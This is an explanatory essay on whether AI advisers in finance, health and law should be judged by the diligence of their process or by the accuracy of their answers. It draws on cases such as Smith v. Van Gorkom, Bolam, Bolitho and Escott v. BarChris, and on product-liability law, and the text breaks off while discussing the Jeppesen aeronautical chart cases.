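# Should AI advisers be judged on their diligence or on the accuracy of their answers?

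## The two standards and the question they raise for AI

Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and others who give advice for a living owe legal duties to the people they advise. Courts and regulators judge whether advisers have met these duties in two main ways. Under a process duty, they look at how the adviser produced the advice, given what the adviser could have known at the time. Under a duty of result, an adviser who fails to deliver the promised or required result is in breach, however careful the work was. For example, a surgeon usually has a duty to operate carefully but is not in breach just because the patient does not recover. A courier who guarantees delivery by noon is in breach if the package arrives later, even if the courier took care.

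AI systems now give much of the same advice. An AI adviser is an AI system that gives a person analysis or a recommendation to act on, in fields such as money, health or law. Some are general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others are specialised tools used inside a bank or a clinic. There is no settled view on whether to judge them by their diligence or their accuracy. The choice matters because an AI adviser can consult good sources and reason sensibly but still give a false answer, or reach a true one by a method that no competent professional would accept.

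### Two kinds of duty

Article 5.1.4 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, separates a "duty to achieve a specific result" from a "duty of best efforts" (the article is reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*). Someone who owes best efforts must try as hard as "a reasonable person of the same kind" would in the same circumstances, so a pharmacist has to do what a reasonable pharmacist would do. A commentary by OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean, treats the common-law duty of best efforts as equivalent to what lawyers in continental Europe call an obligation of means.

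One contract can contain both duties. A pension adviser may promise to file a form by Friday, which is a result, and also to recommend a suitable course, which is normally a matter of effort and skill. Problems arise when the parties don't make clear which duty they meant. The European Commission bought Covid-19 vaccines for the EU's member states under contracts with "best efforts" clauses, and a lawsuit against the producer AstraZeneca followed in Brussels in 2021. *Best Efforts in the Taxonomy of Obligation* (Schanze, 2021) gives those contracts as examples of a problematic use of such clauses. A missed delivery is enough to show a breach if the supplier owes a result, but if it owes only effort, the buyer has to show that the supplier could reasonably have done more.

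### Two questions for an AI adviser

In an invented example that ignores tax, a woman of 62 has a pension that guarantees her £12,000 a year for life, rising with prices. The scheme offers her £250,000 now to give it up, and she asks an AI adviser whether to accept. If she takes the money, spends £12,000 a year in today's prices and earns nothing above inflation, it runs out when she is about 83. With a return of 2% a year above inflation it lasts until she is about 89, and with 3% until about 95. Whether she would do better to keep the pension therefore depends on how long she lives and what markets do. Nobody knows either when she asks, so the adviser's answer is a judgement that may take twenty years to test.

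Suppose a patient who already takes one drug receives a prescription for another and asks an AI adviser whether he can take them together. Pharmacists' reference works list known drug interactions. Dose or kidney disease may complicate the answer, but anyone can look up the core of it in a few minutes.

Article 5.1.5 of the UNIDROIT Principles lists considerations that help decide which duty a party owes: how the contract expresses the obligation, the price and other terms, the degree of risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence the performance. The pension and drug cases differ most in their degree of risk. Even an excellent adviser cannot ensure that a pension choice turns out well, whereas a competent one can almost always report a listed interaction correctly. The client's influence complicates both cases, since the woman may spend faster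 than she planned and the patient may forget to mention a third medicine. The Principles are meant for commercial contracts, so neither person could normally rely on them, but the considerations make sense outside that setting.

### Four possible cases

An adviser can be careful or careless, and the answer can be right or wrong. That gives four combinations, shown here for the drug question.

| Case | What the adviser does | Process duty | Duty of result |
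|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and right | Checks a current reference and reports the interaction correctly | Met | Met |
| Careful and wrong | Checks the same reference, which omits a dangerous interaction | Met | Broken |
| Careless and right | Guesses, and the guess happens to be correct | Broken | Met |
| Careless and wrong | Guesses, and the guess is false | Broken | Broken |

An adviser who is careful and right meets both standards, and one who is careless and wrong meets neither. The standards give different results when an adviser is careful but wrong, or careless but right.

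When the careful adviser's reference work had a gap, the patient was injured even though nobody behaved badly in advising him. The patient bears that loss under a process duty, while the adviser bears it under a duty of result, even though a reasonable colleague would have given the same answer.

A careless adviser who guesses correctly rarely ends up in court, because a negligence claim requires harm and the patient was not harmed. A regulator or professional body may still want to act, since the same guesswork will eventually injure someone. This concern is greater with an AI adviser than with a single pharmacist, because one system can repeat a careless practice in thousands of conversations before any of them causes harm.

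The pension question produces the same four combinations, but they are harder to recognise. An AI adviser might tell the woman to take the £250,000 without asking about her health, her other income or her debts. If markets then do very well, this careless advice will look excellent when she is 82. Placing an answer to her question in the table also requires saying what would make it "right".

### Three meanings of accuracy

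People use the word "accurate" for at least three different things, and a duty of result means something different under each.

An answer may correctly state a fact, such as whether two drugs interact. Pension advice also contains such facts, such as the yearly amount a scheme guarantees or the tax rate on a withdrawal. Someone with the right documents can check them on the day the adviser gives the answer.

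An answer may also contain a forecast, such as "Your investments will grow by 3% a year above inflation", which no document can verify in advance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, warns in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that AI cannot predict how an investment will perform. A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out false. A single outcome can hardly refute a forecast given as a probability, because an adviser who gives events an 80% chance expects such events not to happen one time in five.

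Finally, a system may have a low error rate over many answers. Suppose an AI adviser answers 99.5% of drug questions correctly. Over a million questions, it still gives 5,000 wrong answers, and the high average doesn't help the patients who receive them. The rate also depends on which questions people ask. A system may do very well on common pairs of drugs and badly on rare ones, and the weakness will barely affect its score on a test made up mostly of common pairs. A developer can still make a binding promise about the rate. The law firm HSF Kramer, summarising a draft UK legal statement on AI harms, describes a contract in which the developer warrants that its system will reach a certain accuracy threshold. If the system misses the threshold, the developer is in breach even if it took care. If the system meets the threshold, a wrong answer to one patient does not breach that warranty.

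A recommendation such as "keep the pension" does not fit neatly under any of these headings. It rests on facts and forecasts, but also on what the woman needs and how much risk she can stand. The most we can ask is that it be sound, meaning that it follows sensibly from her circumstances and the odds at the time. A sound recommendation can still turn out badly. She may keep the pension, die at 66 after collecting £48,000, and leave her children much less than the lump sum would have left them.

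Imagine a thousand women in her position, each with an 80% chance that keeping the pension will turn out better than taking the money. The best available advice to every one of them is to keep it, but on average about 200 will end up worse off for doing so. An adviser required to secure the better outcome for each woman would fail those 200, but advising them all to take the money would fail about 800. However skilled, the adviser can't avoid all 200 failures without learning something that distinguishes the women, such as which of them are seriously ill. Far fewer errors are unavoidable on drug questions, because the correct answer usually exists already and better work can find it.

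The same arithmetic suggests that outcomes are evidence of the quality of advice once there are enough of them. A record of 200 bad outcomes in a thousand is very different from a record of 800, even though one woman's bad outcome is almost no evidence about her adviser. But pension outcomes arrive slowly, and they are not independent, because all thousand women live through the same markets. A long boom could make good advice look poor for most of them at once.

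### Who can owe the duty

A duty needs someone to owe it, and AI systems lack legal personality, the status that allows people and companies to own property, make contracts and be sued. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that English law does not recognise AI as a legal person and that, as of June 2026, no proposal to change this was before Parliament. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought it unclear whether any current system is advanced enough to warrant the status, but expects the option to receive more consideration if the technology develops quickly.

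The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted theirs.

Argentina comes closest to an exception. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill that would allow AI agents to run companies, with or without human shareholders. But even the most autonomous format needs a human legal representative, and a human promoter has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that by August the bill was in the Senate and the government had decided to rework the part on automated companies after objections.

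Making the AI itself liable also raises an economic problem. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. Their owners could split one business among many entities with very little money in each, leaving an injured client who won a judgment with little to collect. Many of these entities would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm across all of them at once. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper likewise reject legal personality for AI in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They also think calling AI systems "mere tools" is too simple, but they hold that liability must ultimately fall on human beings or on legal persons such as companies.

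That leaves three candidates. The provider is the company that develops and supplies the AI system. The deployer is the firm or professional that uses the system to serve clients, patients or customers. An individual professional who relies on the system may owe a duty too. If the woman of 62 types her question into a general chatbot at home, she deals only with the provider. If she uses an assistant on her pension company's website, the pension company is a deployer. If the patient asks a pharmacist, who asks an AI system and passes on its answer, the pharmacist's professional duty also applies.

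Holding an AI adviser to a duty is therefore shorthand for judging these people partly by what the system did. Suppose the duty is one of process, and the system told the woman to take the lump sum without asking about her health. The omission is evidence about the provider or deployer, who may have failed to test for it or may have seen it in testing and done nothing. It is not conclusive, because a provider can test a system thoroughly and still supply one that occasionally leaves out an important question. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a summary of the final UK statement, says that in many cases negligence lies less in the output than in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. Under a duty of result, the client has to show only what result the provider or deployer owed and that they did not deliver it.

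### Why the question is practical now

People already take this kind of advice from AI systems. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA of AI in consumer finance, reports that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. Only 9% of consumers use traditional advice. The 26% comes from Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), which asked 5,026 people with everyday bank accounts how far tools like ChatGPT "provide reliable financial information or advice". It combines those who answered "completely" and "somewhat" reliable, so a good deal of that trust is qualified. Among people aged 55 to 64, the age group of the woman with the pension, the figure was 21%.

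Use is higher for hard decisions. Around a third of those who had recently shopped for a pension or retirement savings product used AI to help them. Only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal route to redress if a general-purpose AI tool gave them bad investment advice. Among people who already use AI for their finances, 41% chose at least one protection they would not have, such as a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though it says that a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. The woman of 62 could therefore have quite different protection depending on which kind of tool she asked.

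## Duties judged by how the adviser worked

Some process duties demand much more work than others. At the lenient end, US courts presume that company directors did their job properly, and shareholders have to prove otherwise. At the demanding end, an investment bank that helps a company sell bonds to the public has to prove that it investigated, and it can't just take the managers' word. Doctors, and trustees who manage other people's money, fall in between. This ranking is rough because these duties also differ in who sets the standard.

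### Company directors

Directors decide what to do with shareholders' money, often quickly and without knowing the outcome. Courts in Delaware, the state where many large US companies are incorporated, review those decisions under the business judgment rule. Until the other side proves otherwise, the court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that the decision was best for the company. Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule*, a law-firm paper, explains that courts look at whether independent directors' decision-making process was reasonable and avoid second-guessing the decisions themselves.

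Directors can therefore make expensive mistakes without being liable. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a text for law students, gives the example of American Express, whose board passed up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing gain. A New York court still cleared the directors.

*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985, is the famous exception. Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had more tax credits than it could use. In September 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, visited Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, and suggested that Pritzker buy the company for $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. To test that price, Van Gorkom had asked a colleague to calculate whether a buyer could borrow most of the money and repay it from Trans Union's own cash flow. The calculation did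 not estimate what the company was worth.

Pritzker wanted an answer within three days. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for the next day without telling most directors its purpose, and described the offer there in twenty minutes. He did not mention that he had proposed the price himself. The directors had no valuation of the company, and the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study it. The chief financial officer told them that $55 was within the range of a fair price but "at the beginning of the range", and nobody asked him why. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago opera season, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

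A majority of the court held the directors liable for gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness, because they had not obtained the important information reasonably available to them. Nobody had accused them of fraud, bad faith or self-dealing, so the court presumed that they had acted in good faith and treated their motives as irrelevant.

The case illustrates the difference between good faith and reasonable care. Good faith means acting honestly and for the client's benefit, which Trans Union's directors did. Reasonable care is the care a competent person in the same role would take. The directors fell so far short that they failed even Delaware's lenient standard for boards. A pension adviser who sincerely believes that the woman of 62 should take the £250,000, but never asks about her health, could fail in the same way.

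The directors' defence had four parts, and the court rejected each of them:

- They said that Pritzker was offering $17 more than the market price. But they had long believed that the market undervalued the shares, so a premium over that price told them little about what the company was worth.
- They were experienced. The outside directors included four chief executives and a former dean of the University of Chicago's business school. The court replied that experience does not help people who lack the facts.
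- A lawyer had apparently warned them that shareholders might sue if they refused the offer. The court said that this did not justify an uninformed decision.
- They argued that the market had since confirmed the price, because no better bid had succeeded in the following months. The court doubted that the agreement had allowed a real test of the market. It also held that whether the decision of 20 September was informed depended only on what the directors could reasonably have known that day.

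Judging people on what they could have known at the time usually protects them, because a court cannot then use later bad news against them. In the Trans Union case, it also stopped the directors from using later good news in their favour. The court did not need to find that the $55 price was too low. The board resembles the careless adviser whose guess may have been correct.

The directors could easily have met the standard. The court said that the law did not require an outside valuation, and that directors may rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. But the reports have to be worth relying on, and the directors have to read them with some care. If anyone had questioned the chief financial officer, he would presumably have said that his figures were rough and not designed to measure the company's fair value.

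Even this modest demand caused an outcry. Open Casebook reports that insurance premiums for directors soared, and that Delaware's legislature soon let companies adopt charters that free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. Such charters are now standard, and Open Casebook says it is doubtful that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today even without one. *Van Gorkom* therefore helps define what it means to be uninformed, but it is weaker evidence of what usually happens to uninformed directors.

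### Doctors and other professionals

English courts expect more from a doctor than honesty and the absence of gross negligence, but they largely let the medical profession decide what is careful enough. The standard comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, a psychiatric treatment that uses electric current to cause a seizure. According to *A responsible body of medical men*, an article from MDDUS, which defends doctors against claims, a distinguished psychiatrist testified for Bolam that it was "foolhardy" not to hold the patient down. Other experts thought the doctor had acted appropriately, and several thought it unnecessary to warn patients about fractures.

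*The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, quotes the judge's direction to the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". It makes no difference that other doctors would have done something else. The jury found for the hospital. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a case note for surveyors, says that lawyers widely accept the test for negligence in all professions, so it also applies to accountants and financial advisers.

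The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, later considered the role of outcomes in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*. Lord Scarman said that a patient could not prove negligence just by showing that an operation had turned out to be unnecessary. The doctors were not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted their decision as proper when they made it.

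The difficulty is that a whole group of professionals may share a bad habit. The House of Lords addressed this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing problems and had two frightening episodes in one afternoon. Each time a nurse called the senior doctor, who neither came nor made sure that a deputy did. After a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage and later died.

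The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come or sent someone. Patrick's mother also had to show that a visit would have made a difference. Only a breathing tube, inserted before the third episode, would have saved him, and the trial judge accepted the doctor's evidence that she would not have inserted one. The mother could therefore win only if not inserting a tube would itself have been negligent. Five experts said that any competent doctor would have inserted one, at the latest after the second episode. Three said that the symptoms the nurses described did not call for it. The judge had some sympathy with the argument that not inserting a tube was illogical, but he did not think he could substitute his own view for the experts'.

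The House of Lords agreed with him, and the mother lost. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the judgment, added a condition to the *Bolam* test. If a judge is satisfied that a body of expert opinion "cannot be logically supported at all", a doctor cannot use that opinion as a defence. He expected this to happen very rarely. Here, inserting the tube would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child, so there was at least a rational case for waiting.

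He gave two examples of accepted practices that had failed such scrutiny. One was a common practice among Hong Kong lawyers. In the other, *Hucks v Cole*, a doctor knew that a patient's infected skin contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. One judge said that courts should look especially hard at a gap in professional practice when the danger is grave and precautions are cheap and easy.

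In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided that the *Bolam* test did not apply to a doctor's "advisory role", as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deciding what alternative treatments are reasonable* puts it. A doctor has to take reasonable care to tell the patient about material risks, and the profession's usual practice does not settle which risks are material. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would.

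The court drew the boundary more precisely in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs to a man admitted to hospital with chest pains. He was not in pain when she saw him, and there was no clear diagnosis of the heart inflammation that the drugs treat. He died after a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital. His family argued that a court should decide which alternative treatments were reasonable enough to mention. The Supreme Court instead applied the *Bolam* test to that choice. It said doctors would otherwise have to describe treatments they did not consider reasonable, which could confuse patients and encourage defensive medicine, where doctors act mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

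The courts therefore treat two parts of an adviser's work differently. Drawing up the list of sensible options is a matter of professional skill, judged by the standard of responsible colleagues. Once an option is on the list, the client's own concerns determine which of its risks the adviser has to explain. If English courts judged pension advice in the same way, an adviser could leave out an exotic investment that responsible colleagues would reject. But if the woman of 62 would care about running out of money at 83, the adviser would have to tell her about that risk, even if colleagues rarely mention it.

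Lawyers expect English courts to keep using these tests when professionals rely on AI. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, discusses the same legal statement that Freshfields summarised and says *Bolam* is likely to remain central. *Bolitho* could also count against a clinician who refuses to use AI. A radiologist who ignores a system that is good at finding tumours may need to give a logical reason.

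### Trustees and pension fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first, such as a trustee who invests a family's savings. In the older US trust cases, courts expected trustees to invest as a prudent person would invest his own property, considering both the safety of the capital and the regularity of the income. The Congressional Research Service's *Tittle v. Enron Corp. and Fiduciary Duties Under ERISA* explains that Congress drew on this body of law when it wrote ERISA, the 1974 statute that governs most private US pension plans.

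Under ERISA, the people who manage a pension plan, called fiduciaries, must be loyal to its members, act prudently, diversify its investments and follow the plan's documents where these comply with the statute. The text, available on OpenJurist, defines prudence as the care, skill and diligence that a prudent person "acting in a like capacity and familiar with such matters" would use in the circumstances "then prevailing". Ignorance is therefore a weak defense, because fiduciaries are compared with someone who knows the work. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that judges ask objectively whether the fiduciary used proper methods to investigate and evaluate an investment "at the time of the transaction".

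The pension fiduciary's duty is more demanding than the rule for directors, since members don't have to prove gross negligence. It also gives judges more discretion than *Bolam*, under which a doctor usually wins by showing that a responsible group of colleagues would have done the same. A pension fiduciary can call experts too, but the judge still has to decide whether the fiduciary's investigation was adequate for the investment in question.

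The CFA Institute's *Prudence Under ERISA*, a 1977 summary of statements by Labor Department staff, reports that ERISA's prudent man rule is not necessarily a "prudent expert" rule, so not every manager has to be a specialist. It mentions very small plans in particular. The staff also thought Congress had wanted to give pension managers more freedom than trustees of family money had. Pension managers did not have to invest only in a short list of the largest companies, and they were supposed to consider how each investment affected the whole portfolio's risk.

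The prudent investor rule, which most US states have adopted for ordinary trusts, works in a similar way. Courts look at an investment as part of the whole portfolio, and they judge the trustee's decision on the facts at the time. Suppose a trustee puts 5% of a fund into a risky new company, which fails, while the other 95% grows by 6%, so the fund as a whole gains 0.7%. A court that looked at the failed company alone might think the trustee had been reckless, but a small, risky holding can be sensible in a varied portfolio. The trustee would still need to have thought about the purchase. If he had bought the shares on a friend's tip without reading anything, the gain on the rest of the fund would not make the purchase prudent.

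ERISA requires fiduciaries to spread a plan's investments "unless under the circumstances it is clearly prudent not to do so". In a Fifth Circuit case, the Labor Secretary sued a fiduciary who had put 63% of a plan's assets into one piece of real estate. The trial judge found no breach, and the Secretary appealed. A fixed cap on the share held in any one asset would have made the case much easier to decide, but it would also have put fiduciaries in breach when they had good reasons to exceed it.

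### Securities underwriters

When a US company offers shares or bonds to the public, it files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that investors receive. If the statement contains an important falsehood or omission, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes several groups liable, including the company's directors, everyone who signed the statement, and the investment banks that help to sell the securities (the underwriters).

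The company cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful. The others can, which is why Lenz describes the underwriter's liability as "not absolute" in *The Underwriter's Duty of "Due Diligence" Under Section 11*. But unlike a doctor, whose negligence the patient has to prove, they must themselves prove that they investigated reasonably and believed, on reasonable grounds, that the document was true. The standard is the care a prudent person would take in managing his own property.

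Their burden is lighter for parts of the document that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts. Under the provision quoted in Bracewell's *Section 11 in Review* (2024), someone other than the expert needs only to have not believed that those parts were untrue and to have had no reasonable ground to believe so.

*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968), a federal trial court decision from the Southern District of New York, shows how much checking the other parts require. BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds to the public in May 1961. Its prospectus reported $6,905,000 of unfilled orders, but the correct figure was $2,415,000. The prospectus also did not disclose that officers had lent the company money, that customers were falling behind on their payments, or that over $1 million of the proceeds would go largely to paying old debts.

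A partner at Drexel, the lead underwriter, read about the industry, contacted BarChris's banks and attended three long meetings about the draft. Drexel's lawyer told BarChris that the order figure had to be "hard and fast", not "puffy", and BarChris's representatives agreed. He also asked whether BarChris might have to take back bowling alleys from customers who could not pay, and BarChris's treasurer said no. These were sensible questions, and honest answers would have revealed most of the problems.

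But nobody compared the answers with the company's records. A junior lawyer spent one day at BarChris's office, mainly reading minutes. He asked for the major contracts but could later remember seeing only an insurance policy. Minutes were missing for several executive committee meetings, which the treasurer said had dealt with routine matters. In fact, the committee had discussed customers' unpaid debts and had heard that BarChris was building, or about to build, twelve alleys for which it had no contracts.

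The judge held that underwriters "must make some reasonable attempt to verify the data submitted to them". The underwriters had argued that business could not function if people had to distrust a company's officers. The judge accepted that a director might rely on officers whose job is to manage the details, but an underwriter does not choose those officers, and they have an interest in making the company look good. Making underwriters responsible would not help investors if underwriters could simply repeat what the company had told them.

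The judge reached the same conclusion about Grant, a BarChris director who had drafted much of the document and whose law firm advised the company. Grant had honestly believed that the document was true, and the judge accepted his integrity. Grant was still liable because he had accepted assurances that he could easily have checked. He had not read the company's main financing agreements or asked to see the contracts behind the order figure. The judge did not expect him to audit the company, but said it was reasonable to require "a check of matters easily verifiable." Grant and the underwriters could rely on the accountants for the audited 1960 figures, which they had no reason to doubt.

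How much checking is required also depends on what the investigator already knows. FindLaw's *Underwriter Due Diligence* describes a later case, involving Goldman Sachs, in which a court held that an underwriter's normal procedures were not enough once it had information suggesting a problem. A checklist that is adequate for one company may therefore be inadequate for another that the underwriter has reason to suspect.

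More checking costs money. *Recent Developments Under Securities Regulations in the United States*, an early reaction to *BarChris* in the Alberta Law Review, reports that lawyers, accountants and underwriters were making more thorough examinations, which had made financing more expensive.

### Why courts judge conduct

One reason to judge conduct is that results depend partly on luck, as in the pension example. The surgeon in *Maynard* likewise had to decide before anyone knew what the operation would reveal. Judging the work on what people could have known at the time also gives courts some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency, shown in experiments, to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened.

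The other main reason is that a professional who had to guarantee good results would become an insurer. Take the thousand women from the earlier example, 200 of whom end up worse off after receiving the best available advice. If those 200 lose an average of £50,000 each and the adviser has to cover their losses, the bill is £10 million, which would add £10,000 to the fee of each of the thousand clients. Some might be glad of the insurance, but others would rather pay less and bear the risk themselves. An adviser who couldn't charge that much would have a reason to turn away people with uncertain prospects, who may need advice most.

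This argument is strongest when even excellent work often leads to bad outcomes. It is weaker for drug questions, where a guarantee would add little to the price because careful work leaves few losses to cover.

### Two objections

Critics say process duties let a profession set its own standard. Under *Bolam*, a doctor can win with the support of a minority of colleagues, even if most of the experts and the judge find the other side more convincing. *The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that judges are deferring to "the very profession whose standards are in question". Defenders reply that judges lack the training to choose between two respectable schools of medical thought. If they did choose, a doctor could follow a sound practice and still be found negligent because a court preferred another one.

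The Singapore comment answers this fairly well. Judges choose between competing experts in every other kind of case, and preferring the five experts in *Bolitho* to the three would not have meant ignoring medical opinion. Logical scrutiny helps only when a practice has no rational defence, and a capable expert can nearly always think of one. Australian courts have gone further by treating professional practice as evidence of what is careful, but not as conclusive. The court in *BarChris* also departed from a profession's customs. The judge accepted that underwriters usually thought of the prospectus as the company's document, but still held them responsible for it.

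Critics also worry that advisers can substitute careful paperwork for care. Grant, for example, sent BarChris's officers two written questionnaires. He asked in one whether they owed the company money, but in neither did he ask whether the company owed them money, so the loans that mattered did not come up. Drexel's lawyers gave the underwriters a formal opinion that cited "numerous conferences" and many questions with satisfactory answers, but they also said in it that they had not otherwise verified the information. Both files would have impressed a reader who did not compare them with the company's books.

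Courts still need records, though. Trans Union's directors said they had approved the sale on condition that the company could accept a better offer, but the minutes mentioned no such condition, and the court did not believe the directors. Clyde & Co advises clinicians to write down why they chose an AI chatbot, what they asked it, how they applied its answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. A clinician who does this while making the decision may notice a mistake, but one who fills in the same four answers at the end of a shift will have an equally good file. A court may discover the difference only if a patient is harmed and sues.

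## Duties judged by whether the result was right

Under a duty of result, a court would ask only whether the patient got the result that was owed, so the clinician's file would count for little. Some of these duties come from contractual promises, and others come from strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The main example of strict liability is the law on defective products.

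### Promised results

A contractual warranty, in the broad sense, is a promise that something is true or will happen. Whoever breaks that promise owes compensation, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) lists accuracy, reliability and fitness for purpose among the usual subjects of AI contracts, along with clauses that limit or exclude liability. These promises mostly protect businesses. If a developer breaks an accuracy warranty it gave to a hospital, the hospital can claim compensation, but a patient who received a wrong answer normally can't, because the developer promised the patient nothing.

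French lawyers have distinguished obligations of means from obligations of result since the 1920s, when the jurist René Demogue popularised the terms. As with the vaccine contracts, the main difference is what each side has to prove. Someone who owes a result and fails to deliver it can usually escape liability only by proving that an outside event made performance impossible. In the *Mercier* case of 1936, France's highest civil court held that a doctor promises a patient conscientious care in line with current medical knowledge, not a cure.

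English courts start from a similar position, but a professional can still promise a result without saying so. In *Greaves v Baynham Meikle* (1975), a building contractor had agreed to design and build a warehouse where an oil company would move drums of oil with fork-lift trucks. The contractor hired structural engineers to design it and told them about the trucks. Vibration from the trucks later cracked the upper floor, and the Court of Appeal held the engineers liable. Lord Denning concluded that both sides had intended the engineers to design a building fit for that purpose, so the contract contained an unwritten promise to do so.

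Lord Denning did not think that professionals usually promise a particular result. He said that a surgeon doesn't guarantee a cure and a solicitor doesn't guarantee to win, but a dentist who makes false teeth does promise that they will fit. The dentist can measure the patient's gums and adjust the teeth until they fit, whereas a surgeon cannot control how a body heals and a solicitor cannot control what the judge decides. Professionals also have a commercial reason to avoid guaranteeing results, because their indemnity policies often exclude liability that arises only from the guarantee. An engineer who gives one may therefore have to honour it without insurance.

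A contract for careful work can contain a strict promise about one part of the work. In *Platform Funding v Bank of Scotland* (2008), a lender asked a surveyor to value a house, and the dishonest borrower showed him a different one. Most of the judges held that the surveyor had broken his contract, though he had not been careless, because he had promised without qualification to inspect the right house. He owed only reasonable care in estimating its value.

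The provider of an AI adviser could likewise guarantee that its system will check the current edition of a drug reference before answering, without guaranteeing that the reference is complete. If the system answers from memory, the provider has broken its promise even if the answer is correct. The provider could also promise that the system will report every drug interaction listed in that edition, since it can test for this. If it promised that the woman of 62 would be better off keeping her pension, however, it would be betting on her lifespan and the markets.

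British consumer law also treats the two kinds of duty differently. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a service provider must use reasonable care and skill. Digital content a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and fit for any particular purpose the consumer has made known, however careful the supplier was. A paid subscription to an AI adviser looks like both a service and digital content, and it isn't settled which rule would apply to a wrong answer.

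### What makes a product defective

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it promised nothing about it. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held a manufacturer strictly liable to a man whose power tool had thrown a piece of wood at his head. Other US states followed, and what is now the European Union adopted its own rules in 1985. But the injured person still has to show that the product was defective, and a sharp kitchen knife is not defective just because someone cuts a finger on it.

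The law firm Epstein Becker Green, in an article on AI liability, describes the three kinds of product defect that US courts recognise. An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when a bottle leaves the factory with a crack. A product has a design defect if every item is unreasonably dangerous even when made as intended. The third kind is a failure to warn, where the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or should have known about.

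The cracked bottle is the simplest case, because the maker is liable no matter how good its quality control was. Claims about design and warnings, however, often depend on what was reasonable. Many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and whether the maker gave reasonable warnings about the risks that remained.

A wrong answer from an AI adviser is rarely like a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, because users of the same version generally share the same model, and occasional false answers are a by-product of its design. An injured patient would therefore usually have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective.

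The system in the earlier example gives 5,000 wrong answers to a million drug questions. If looking up both drugs in a reference work before answering cut this to 1,000 and cost a penny a question, preventing 4,000 errors would cost £10,000, or £2.50 each. Some of those errors could kill, so a court would have good reason to call the design without the lookup defective.

To remove the other 1,000 errors, the provider might have to pay a pharmacist £5 to review each answer. Even if the pharmacist caught every mistake, this would cost £5 million, or £5,000 per error, and people might lose a cheap service available at night. A court could reasonably decide that the system was not defective without this review. A patient harmed by one of these errors might then lose their case, even though the answer was plainly wrong.

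This is close to a negligence inquiry, but the patient has to criticise only the design. It doesn't matter which engineer should have thought of the lookup, or whether the company's managers approved the design in good faith.

### Aeronautical charts and a mushroom book

None of this helps the patient unless what caused the harm is a product, which courts have found especially hard to decide when the harm came from information.

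In 1964 an airliner hit high ground while approaching Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The crew's chart came from Jeppesen, a company that turned government data into charts for pilots. The data was correct, but the chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, although one covered fifteen miles and the other three. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product.

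The same court went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), after an aircraft crashed in Alaska. This time the government's landing procedure was faulty, and Jeppesen had reproduced it accurately in its chart. The court still held Jeppesen strictly liable. A company can therefore be liable for repeating someone else's error in a chart, even if it drew the chart well.

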